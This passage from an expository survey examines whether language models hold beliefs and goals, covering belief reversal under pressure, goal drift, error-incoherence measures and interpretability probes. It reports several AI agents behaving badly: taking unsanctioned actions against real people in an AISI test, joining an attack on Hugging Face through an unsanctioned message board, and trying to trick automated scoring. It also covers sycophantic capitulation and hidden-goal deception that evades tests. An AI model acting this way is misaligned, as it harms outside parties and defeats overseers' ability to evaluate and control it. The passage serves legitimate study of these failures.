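The tests described so far compare answers from separate conversations, but Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for reversals within one conversation. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, so that giving it up would require changing many others. They expect people to protect such beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them. For example, someone who can't rebut a philosopher's argument that nobody knows arithmetic will still use arithmetic to count their change.

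They chose five propositions: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation the user first asserted something false, such as that the Earth is flat. After the model rejected this, the user pressed it for up to 20 turns by appealing to trust, raising general doubts about whether a system trained on text can know anything, using the model's earlier concessions, and criticising its way of arguing. The user never offered evidence against the proposition itself.

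The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They ran each conversation five times at temperature zero. They counted a model as giving way if it accepted the false statement or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted that it wasn't certain.

Every model gave way at some point. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns, often after appeals to trust alone. Some of the newer ones resisted those appeals and gave way only when the user turned to arguments about knowledge and about the models' own style of reasoning. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these propositions as claims to defend as long as they had a reply, not as fixed points. They present this as evidence that the propositions were not core beliefs under the conditions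 tested, but do not claim that the models have no core beliefs.

The scoring makes the failures look more uniform than they may have been. The researchers recorded a failure if a model gave way in at least one of the five runs, so a model that gave way once scored the same as one that gave way every time. If a model had a 10% chance of giving way in each run, and the runs were independent, it would fail with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The paper doesn't report how often each model gave way, and it doesn't separate accepting the falsehood from suspending judgement. When a newer model resisted, the researchers tried other arguments until one worked. Their method can therefore show that a model can be argued out of a belief, but not how difficult that is.

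The study also had no human control group. Sokol and colleagues predict that people facing the same script would more often admit that they had lost the argument but keep the belief. That is plausible, but some people might agree to almost anything to end such a conversation. The study did not test less important beliefs for comparison either. If a model gave up a minor fact after two turns and the shape of the Earth after fifteen, it would be protecting the second more than the first, which is part of what makes a belief core. Earlier work by Kim and Thorne, which Sokol and colleagues cite, found that models sometimes protected central facts but often treated all claims as equally open to revision.

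A model that says the Earth is flat may also be accommodating the user or playing a part. The researchers tried to exclude this by discouraging hypothetical agreement in their prompts and by not counting openly hypothetical replies. But a model can play along without saying so, and it can treat an instruction to be sincere as part of the role. After GPT-4o gave in and agreed that the Earth is flat, it described the horizon of a flat Earth and a sun circling above it. Sokol and colleagues note that this could come from a changed belief or from reasoning within a supposition.

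After a model has agreed that 2 + 2 = 5, the user could ask it to add up a restaurant bill later in the same conversation. This could help to show whether the model changed its belief or was only accommodating the user. If the total is right, the model can still add correctly and was probably accommodating the user. If it repeats the error in the bill, its belief may have changed, but a model that was pretending consistently would also get the bill wrong. Tests of the model's internal states, which Sokol and colleagues recommend, might distinguish those cases.

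The weight of this evidence also depends heavily on which agent holds the belief. The models began by rejecting the false statement, and a conversation does not change the network, so the next conversation will normally begin with the same rejection. If a single agent is behind all conversations, its belief that the Earth is round is very stable as a starting point. The reversals count mainly against an agent that exists within one conversation, since it abandoned a well-founded view without learning anything new about the Earth.

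The improvement between the two groups of models can be interpreted in more than one way, because developers have trained newer models against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sokol and colleagues don't think this makes the resulting resistance any less real, since training could also produce a core belief. Their test is whether the resistance extends to propositions and kinds of pressure that the training did not cover.

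### Goals during a long task

Some language models now work as agents in the software sense, meaning that they carry out long tasks in many steps on their own. Goal drift occurs when such a system gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studied this in a stock-trading simulation, where the model had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models held to the goal well within a single conversation, even under pressure to abandon it.

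The researchers then started the same models from the record of a weaker model that had already drifted. The stronger models often continued the drift instead of correcting it. An earlier trader's record should affect which trades a model makes next, because it shows what the fund now owns, but it shouldn't affect the goal of trading, which the instructions had set out. When the models continued the drift, they let the record change their goal.

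This could happen because the system's only record of the past is its input, which contains both the instructions and the earlier trades. Trades that match the earlier ones may be a more natural continuation of that text than a return to the instructions. But the same behaviour could also follow from a reasonable guess. Someone who takes over a colleague's portfolio may assume that the colleague had a reason for departing from the written policy. The study found that ambiguity in the prompt sometimes contributed to the drift. How well a model generally prioritised higher-ranked instructions did not reliably predict whether it would drift.

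*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is still no accepted criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation. A system that rightly changes its priorities after receiving new intelligence can look the same from outside as one that is acting on a mistaken interpretation of its orders. The cancelled train and the cancelled interview in the previous section suggest one way to tell them apart. The system should change how it trades if the fund's owners announce that they now want less risk, but it should keep its goal if it learns only that a predecessor traded badly.

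Holding on to a goal isn't always desirable. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that a system that resists drift may also resist correction by the people responsible for it. The researchers assigned the goal in this experiment, so even perfect persistence would have shown only that a model can keep a goal through a long task, not that it has a goal of its own.

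## Differences between repeated runs of the same model

When a model fails a long task, researchers can repeat the task to see whether the model fails the same way every time or in a new way on each attempt. Some hope the pattern will show whether advanced AI systems are likely to pursue goals steadily. This work grew out of a survey in which people ranked a range of entities, including ants and the US Congress.

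### Judging intelligence and coherence separately

Many arguments about the dangers of AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal very consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, doubted this because people, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly undermine their own plans. He proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

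He tested the theory on 14 people he knew, all of whom had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, including one of those four, ranked everything on the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. The six were told to judge coherence by how well a single fixed goal explained the thing's behaviour, how consistent its goals were with each other, and how far it avoided undermining itself. Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis.

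In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, the more intelligent living creatures, organisations and machine learning models each tended to rank lower for coherence within their own group. The judges also considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. They disagreed widely about coherence, though they largely agreed about intelligence, and Sohl-Dickstein presented the survey as a pilot whose results were only suggestive.

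Like the experiments with gadgets and robots, the survey measured observers' impressions. Readers who discussed Sohl-Dickstein's post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the forum LessWrong suggested that the judges had mistaken simplicity for coherence. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water will never pull the lever, however dry it gets, but it still seems coherent because a simple description covers everything it does. A person who runs the heating with the window open seems disorganised, but nobody would say that of a thermostat, which can't close windows. Sohl-Dickstein had raised a similar possibility, that crows are as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of the things crows do.

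The result for organisations may also come from how people choose examples. Suppose half of all organisations are intelligent and half are coherent, with no connection between the two, and people can name only those that have at least one of these qualities. Half of the intelligent organisations they name will be coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones will be. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* adds that there were only six judges, and that some may have been considering whether a thing has several distinct personalities.

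Even if the judges were right, a less coherent agent could be better at achieving its goals. Sohl-Dickstein suggests multiplying an agent's total ability by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent that coherently applies 90% of 10 units of ability puts 9 units towards its goals, while one that applies 30% of 100 units puts in 30.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the judges with a measurement. The researchers, who included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

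error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance ÷ error

For a set of questions, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. The result is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes, and it approaches 1 as the mistakes become less consistent.

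Suppose two chatbots answer ten questions many times each, and we count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The first always gets the same four questions wrong. The second gets every question right in 60% of runs. Both are wrong 40% of the time, but their errors have different sources:

| Chatbot | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets the same four wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
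| Gets each question right in 60% of runs | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |

In the second row, the average answer is 0.6, so the squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With this scoring, error incoherence for a single question always equals the share of right answers. If a model is right with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p × (1 − p), so the variance divided by the error is p. A model that improves from 60% to 90% on a question makes a quarter as many mistakes, but its error incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

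Hägele and colleagues used this kind of scoring for software tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic measure of the distance between probabilities, and they report that squared distances gave similar results. They also asked the most advanced models to give a probability for each option, so that a model could indicate uncertainty without switching between answers.

The models, all from summer 2025 or earlier, included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks were science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question.

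Only some of the variance came from differences between runs on identical input. In the safety and software tests, the model received the same input every time. In the science and general knowledge tests, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers with each, so changes in the prompt also contributed to the variance.

### Longer reasoning and harder questions

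Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding was that error incoherence increased as models reasoned longer or took more actions. They sorted questions by how much a model wrote before answering, or by how many actions it took in the software tasks, and compared groups of equal size. The increase appeared in all the models and tasks.

The models were also less accurate on questions that took them longer, so difficulty could explain the difference. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question into a half with more reasoning and a half with less. The two halves had similar accuracy, but error incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning.

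This comparison keeps the question the same, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors. A run might become long because the model made an uncertain choice early on and kept returning to it. When the researchers used the developers' settings to give models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so length alone can't be the cause.

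The finding about length means that on long tasks the models often failed at things they could also get right. One reader of a critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, thought the finding was trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes, so the share of error due to mistakes must rise. But systematic errors are mistakes too, and more mistakes do not automatically raise error incoherence. If harder questions reduced the accuracy of the second chatbot in the table from 60% to 30%, its error incoherence would also fall to 30%.

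Undetected mistakes in the answer keys could exaggerate the difference between easy and hard questions. Hägele and colleagues assumed there were none. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer seems to make the same error every time. This matters most on easy questions, where a capable model makes few real errors.

The researchers did not investigate the cause of the effect, but they suggest that random deviations accumulate during a long task unless something corrects them. This explanation is incomplete, because systematic deviations accumulate too. Suppose each step moves a result 0.1 units off course on average, with independent random variation of variance 1. After one step, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 1, so error incoherence is 99%. After 100 steps, the bias is 10, so the squared bias and the variance are both 100, and error incoherence has fallen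 to 50%. For error incoherence to rise instead, the random deviations must affect each other. This is likely in language models, because an early random choice becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

Combining answers reduces the variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. With groups of four, the variance fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers would reduce the variance of the second chatbot in the table from 0.24 to 0.06, and its error incoherence from 60% to 27%. This method can't be applied to actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

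### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. But on the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy.

A model can make fewer errors and still have higher error incoherence. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20 on hard questions, while a large model has 0.10 and 0.15. The large model's total error is half as large, at 0.25 instead of 0.50, but its error incoherence is 60% instead of 40%, because its squared bias is lower by a larger proportion than its variance.

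Other model families gave mixed results. According to the critical post, error incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell as the models got larger in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. On MMLU, Meta's Llama 3 models did not show this rise even in the hardest group.

Variance's share of the error grew most clearly with model size in an artificial task. The researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function by moving towards it in short steps. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target before they could reach it reliably. The largest network had only about 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), whereas the largest Qwen3 model tested has 32 billion. The networks always chose the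 most probable next token, so the variance in this task came from different starting points rather than from random sampling.

According to the critical post, the researchers put too much emphasis on the results that showed an increase. One of the researchers replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that intelligence and error incoherence rose together in two of the three settings shown in one of the paper's figures. But those two settings were the 2023 survey and the task with small networks. For actual language models, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that making a model larger does not reliably make its errors more consistent.

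### What the ratio leaves out

The critical post imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model hardly ever makes a mistake, yet its error incoherence is almost 100%. The author who replied said this would still be a better position, because any unwanted goal the model pursued would change from run to run. That may be relevant to safety, but high error incoherence does not show that a system has no stable goal. A pharmacist who misreads one prescription in ten thousand, each time in a different way, has an error incoherence close to 100%, but she is clearly trying to fill prescriptions correctly.

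At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error incoherence of 0. The author accepted this. Another reader defended the measure, arguing that the study concerns highly capable systems, so a broken model's score doesn't matter. The example still shows that a model can make consistent errors without having a goal.

Sensible variation can also raise the ratio. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, as the dodging animal does. If researchers treated "rock" as the right answer, a perfect player would have an error incoherence of 33%. Someone who always played paper would score 0% and so seem more coherent, although any opponent could soon learn to beat them.

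Variance between runs can come from failures with different causes. A program that repairs software might lose track of an instruction it received thousands of words earlier, or never open a file that would have revealed a problem. It might also read everything relevant but resolve two conflicting instructions differently in each run. Repeating the lost instruction just before the decision should fix the first failure, but not the others. All three would have the same error incoherence if they produced the same spread of results.

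Some of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used instead of "error incoherence". Responding to the critical post, one author said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. The author distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single run fit together. The researchers later revised their summary of the study to clarify that they had not measured how consistent a model's successes are.

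### What errors can show about goals

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance with behaviour that serves no stable goal, but neither association is reliable. A beginner who aims at the centre of a dartboard scatters her darts all round it, so her error is mostly variance even though her goal never changes. A dart-firing machine with a bent barrel has no goal, but its error is almost entirely bias because it hits the same wrong spot every time.

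According to the critical post, the small networks were biased because they were unable to follow the path they had learned to imitate, not because they were aiming at some other point. Similarly, a language model might give the same wrong answer to a science question in all 30 runs because the mistake was common in its training text.

To learn about goals, we would need to know what happens after a mistake. If the beginner's first dart lands to the left and she aims further right with the next, she is correcting towards the centre. An agent repairing software might break different tests in two runs but notice and fix both, and the final results would not show those corrections.

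When Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers in nearly every run. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it had one of the highest variances in their data. Given this switching, we have little reason to think the model has a settled goal about being disconnected. But if it answers most other safety questions the same way every time, we can't conclude that it has no goals at all.

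Systems with hidden goals pose a further problem, and the critical post objects that the study rules them out by assumption. One of the study's authors replied that a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. This is true only when the system acts on its hidden goal. While it concealed the goal, the test would record only its ordinary mistakes, which could vary as much as any other model's.

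### Ten runs out of 122

Two incidents in July 2026 involved goal-directed conduct that appeared in some runs and not in others. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the one with fewer runs. AISI, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated computer networks, with internet access and without some of the usual safety filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that any caused real harm.

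The 19 actions were not 19 separate decisions to break the rules, because most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The number of runs is therefore a better measure of how often this happened. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
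| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure of 8% does not show this difference between the models. Even for Mythos 5, the true rate is uncertain. If the 43 runs had been independent, any rate between about 11% and 35% would fit the result. But they were not fully independent, because some later agents found and used things an earlier one had left behind.

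The agents also didn't all face the same situation. AISI used two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. The faulty prompt explains only part of the conduct, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

If we score each of Mythos 5's runs as 1 when the agent kept to the task's limits and 0 when it did not, its error incoherence equals the share of runs without unsanctioned action, which is 79%. Most of the error therefore counts as inconsistent. But AISI attributes the unsanctioned actions partly to the agent's persistence in trying to complete the challenge, and one run contained a long series of connected steps. Error incoherence compares results across runs, so it doesn't measure how organised the behaviour was within a run.

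### Agents that shared messages

The other incident involved far more agents. OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, about 1,200 agents worked in separate test environments between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model, and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

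The agents shared what they had learned on an unsanctioned message board, so one agent's actions affected what others did. We therefore can't conclude that this model has a 58% chance of joining such an attack.

Communication between agents can make the results of repeated runs vary widely. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting some forbidden activity, but a 50% chance of joining once another agent has started it and told the rest. If 1,200 agents work alone, about one will take part. If the same agents share messages, the chance that at least one starts is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and about 600 are then likely to join. Repeating the experiment with messages would usually give either no participants or hundreds.

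The number who joined is therefore better evidence of how the agents responded to each other than of what each would have done alone. Greenblatt reports that the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. Hundreds of agents could share this reason because they had similar tasks or had read it on the message board.

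We also can't assume that the other 500 or so agents refused, since some may never have seen the relevant messages. At least one did refuse. A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation* describes an agent that decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

### Conduct that appears in a minority of runs

Conduct that appears in only some runs, as Mythos 5's did in about a fifth, could come from a weak goal, a goal that only some circumstances activate, or no goal. A weak goal would be present in every run, but other considerations, such as staying within the rules, would usually outweigh it. If so, the frequency of the conduct should change gradually as the stakes change. For example, an agent might take a forbidden shortcut in 5% of runs when the shortcut saves a minute, 20% when it saves an hour, and 50% when nothing else works.

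If particular circumstances activate the goal, most cases of the behaviour should occur in those circumstances. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 10 of 50 runs, and 10 of the 50 had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible. If nine of the ten shortcuts come from runs with the faulty prompt, the agent behaves quite predictably once we know the prompt. If only two do, the shortcut is equally common with and without the fault, so the fault doesn't explain it. For the AISI runs, we would have to make this comparison separately for each model, because the models behaved so differently.

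Two agents that start with the same input can also end up in different circumstances, because a random early choice may lead one to a dead end and the other to a solution. Both might be disposed to take the shortcut at a dead end, though only one reaches it. Researchers could test this by saving the record of a run at several points and starting many new runs from each. If the agent takes the shortcut in 5% of runs started just before it writes that the task is impossible, and in 80% of runs started just after, reaching that conclusion probably triggers the shortcut.

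If the agent has no goal, the forbidden step should be an isolated slip that it doesn't follow up. The sustained activity in AISI's most serious case counts against this explanation. But it is weaker evidence of a goal than similar activity by a person would be, because a language model's earlier steps become part of its input and make more steps of the same kind likely. Researchers could check for a goal by adapting the test with the cancelled train and the cancelled interview. They could block the agent's method in some runs, and in others tell it that someone has already solved the challenge.

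AISI's explanation also suggests that the goal may not have been rare. The agents took these actions to complete the challenge, and the agents in the other runs were presumably trying to complete it too. If so, the runs differed in the means they used, like the box in Csibra's experiment that took several routes to one target. That makes the incident some evidence that the agents pursued a goal flexibly, though the testers had set that goal. The agents' beliefs are less clear, because AISI could not establish when, or how far, they understood that they were acting on real people and not in a fictional test.

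## Evidence from inside the models

AISI could not tell from its agents' behaviour whether they believed they were acting on real people. Similarly, when the traveller's chatbot accepted her new arrival time for the coach, it might have changed its view of the timetable or only gone along with her. Researchers with access to a model's network can also look at its internal activity. If some state of the network keeps representing that the coach arrives at 11:00 while the chatbot says 9:00, something stable underlies the changing answer. To be a belief, that state must also influence what the chatbot does.

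### What a probe measures

As a network processes text, it represents each token by a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple program, separate from the model, that learns to predict something from these numbers without seeing the text. To build a probe for truth, researchers give the model many statements, record its activations and label each record "true" or "false". The usual kind of probe then learns a weight *w* for each activation *h*:

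score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

probability of "true" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1. A statement that produces activations of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 1.6, which the probe converts to an 83% probability that the statement is true. A statement that produces activations of 0.1 and 0.8 scores −0.6, which converts to 35%. The weights define a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the higher the probability.

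A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could identify whether each square was black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have contained only a record of the moves, and the probes might have learned to work out the board from that record. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations to change a black square to white, and check whether the model's next move changes to match the edited board.

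### Four standards for an internal belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that a belief-like state should meet four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree.

Accuracy means that the state should usually match the facts on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a test of probes trained on plain statements and then applied to statements in a chat. Given one true and one false statement picked at random, the probe scored the true one higher 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99% in Qwen 3 8B. According to the study, such probes may detect how likely a sentence is, not whether the model believes it. True sentences are often likely ones, so accuracy alone can't show which of these a probe detects.

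Coherence means that the state should be logically consistent and should not change when a sentence is only reworded. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Later probes did better on some logical combinations. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or". *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) applied the four standards to models' claims about consciousness and judged coherence only partly satisfied.

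Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state should work across subjects. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They gave it yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and compared the probe's scores:

margin = score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer

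The total over a set of questions is positive when the probe mostly favours the right answers.

Researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and to answer every question wrongly. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%, and the probe's margin also became negative. But when they also trained the probe on opposite-day conversations, they found a direction that distinguished true from false answers whether or not the model was playing the game. This is a clear case of an internal state staying stable while the model's answers reversed.

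That direction didn't stay reliable in every conversation. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which a chatbot came to describe itself as conscious. On general facts, the model still answered 95% of questions correctly, and the probe's margin stayed roughly the same. On questions about its own consciousness, the share of answers the researchers counted as factual (such as denying subjective experience) fell from 86% to 36%, and the margin became negative. The same thing happened on a topic where the facts are less open to dispute. After a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero.

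Herrmann and Levinstein say that a direction whose meaning reverses for some topics fails uniformity. But the reversals followed a pattern. When the model played both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the margin switched back and forth with the role. After stories that were plainly fiction, it changed much less. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing roles and had not changed its beliefs. Someone who attributes fragmented beliefs to the model could cite the same pattern, since topic and role help predict which answers the model will represent as true.

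Use means that the state helps determine what the model does. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, show why this needs a separate test. They objected to eight models' answers to trivia questions, then searched the activations just before each reply for a direction that separated cases where the model gave up a right answer from cases where it held firm. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, no direction met the standard they had set in advance. In the larger models, a case of giving way scored higher on this direction than a case of holding firm 78% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 71% for Llama-3.1-8B.

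Removing this direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations reduced the rate of reversals by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. Removing it from Llama-3.1-8B had no detectable effect, although the probe for that model had predicted reversals better than chance. So information can be present in a network without influencing its behaviour much. Also, the direction concerns giving way, which a model might do whether or not it still represents its first answer as true.

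### How the persona shifts

Researchers have also looked for directions that correspond to the character a model presents. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) found that such directions can control character traits, and that the training that produces a chatbot can shift its character along them in unexpected ways. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) used similar methods to locate a chatbot's usual persona, the helpful assistant.

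Researchers had three models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 responses. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and compared them with the model's activations when it answered as the usual assistant. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average activations across all roles to those of the usual assistant.

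Moving a model along this axis changed its behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, it gave its real name and said it was a language model. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Lu and colleagues then measured the persona in 100 conversations on each of four topics, with simulated users and up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to their usual persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range on the axis mitigated this.

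The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis at its next reply. It explained only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply, but the movement could still be orderly, because it also depends on where the model was before. Suppose a coding question puts a model at position 10 and an emotional confession puts it at 4. A confession then moves the model by −6 if it follows a coding question and by 0 if it follows another confession. These results suggest that the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said, although Lu and colleagues note that the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far.

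The persona therefore varies with the situation in a regular way, like the behaviour of the children at the summer camp. That counts against the idea that it changes at random, but the assistant may still have no good reason to change. For example, a user's distress doesn't give it a reason to take on a different character. If the persona is the agent, a large enough shift might replace one agent with another. The axis measures only how far a character is from the assistant, so it can't be used to tell what either agent wants. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

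### Detecting a planted concept

Asking a model about its internal state would be simpler, if its reports were accurate. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested their accuracy by adding a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything. For the concept of text in capitals, for example, Lindsey subtracted the model's activations for a comparison text from those for a text in capitals, then added the difference to the activations while the model answered. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

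Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. They reported it before it had visibly affected their text, so they could not have inferred it by reading their own words. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail and that the mechanism may be shallow and narrow.

A 20% success rate can still be good evidence of a capacity. If there were 50 possible concepts, a model that guessed would name the right one in only about 2% of trials. But such a capacity is of limited use for finding out what the model is representing. Suppose researchers plant a concept in half of all trials, and the model reports one in 20% of those trials and in 1% of the others. There is a 95% chance that they planted a concept when the model reports one, but still a 45% chance when it reports nothing.

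Some of the failures may lie in how models report what they detect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied noticing them, but its activations contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last layers before the output. After the model read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. False alarms increased by only 0.6%, so the document had not simply made it say "yes" more often. As with the letters in "strawberry", failing at a task under some conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

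Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell its own statements from slips. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have judged what it had meant partly from its earlier internal state. An agent that stands by some of its statements and disowns others would need an ability like this, but the experiment also shows that researchers can easily mislead the model about what it meant.

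### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs and desires on their own. One problem is that researchers choose what to look for. In the Othello model, probes gave very different results when researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Similarly, a probe for truth might be detecting what experts widely believe, which would match the truth on most test questions.

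Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A climber who thinks his rope is probably sound may still treat it as unsafe and fetch another. If he only needed to tie up a parcel, he would use it. His belief about the rope is the same in both cases, but what he accepts depends on what is at stake. Both states guide action and can be fairly coherent, so a probe might find either. Friedman and Duede say that to tell them apart, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the system does. They say the same of fragmented beliefs, which can be detected only by comparing the system's behaviour across different situations.

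Research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark using electric fields, illustrates the value of watching behaviour. Scientists had studied the fish's responses by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They realised that prey produce much more localised signals only after they watched the fish catch prey. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they had missed in the earlier experiments.

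This objection counts against probing on its own, and Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results. Behavioural evidence is also limited, as the traveller's chatbot showed. A combined test could change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and check whether the internal state changes along with the advice. Lampinen and colleagues came close to what the objection calls for when they found the failure of uniformity by reading the same direction in different conversations.

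Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but that these count as beliefs only if they combine with desires to dispose the model to act. A weather station may store a 0.7 probability of rain, but it doesn't believe that rain is likely, because it has no desires to act on.

The standard of use only partly answers this, because it requires the state to affect the model's output in a way appropriate to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this is hard to check without knowing the system's goals. The same information can lead an honest speaker and a liar to say different things. A stronger test would therefore vary the goal as well as the state. Researchers could edit a chatbot's internal state so that it represents the coach as arriving at 9:00, then ask it in some runs to get the traveller to her interview on time and in others,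 as part of a game, to make her late. The edit should make the chatbot more likely to recommend the coach in the first case and less likely in the second. If it made the chatbot recommend the coach in both, the edited state would be a push towards the word "coach" rather than a belief about when the coach arrives. Even a successful result would concern only goals the researchers had supplied, not the model's own.

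### Reading the internal state during a reversal

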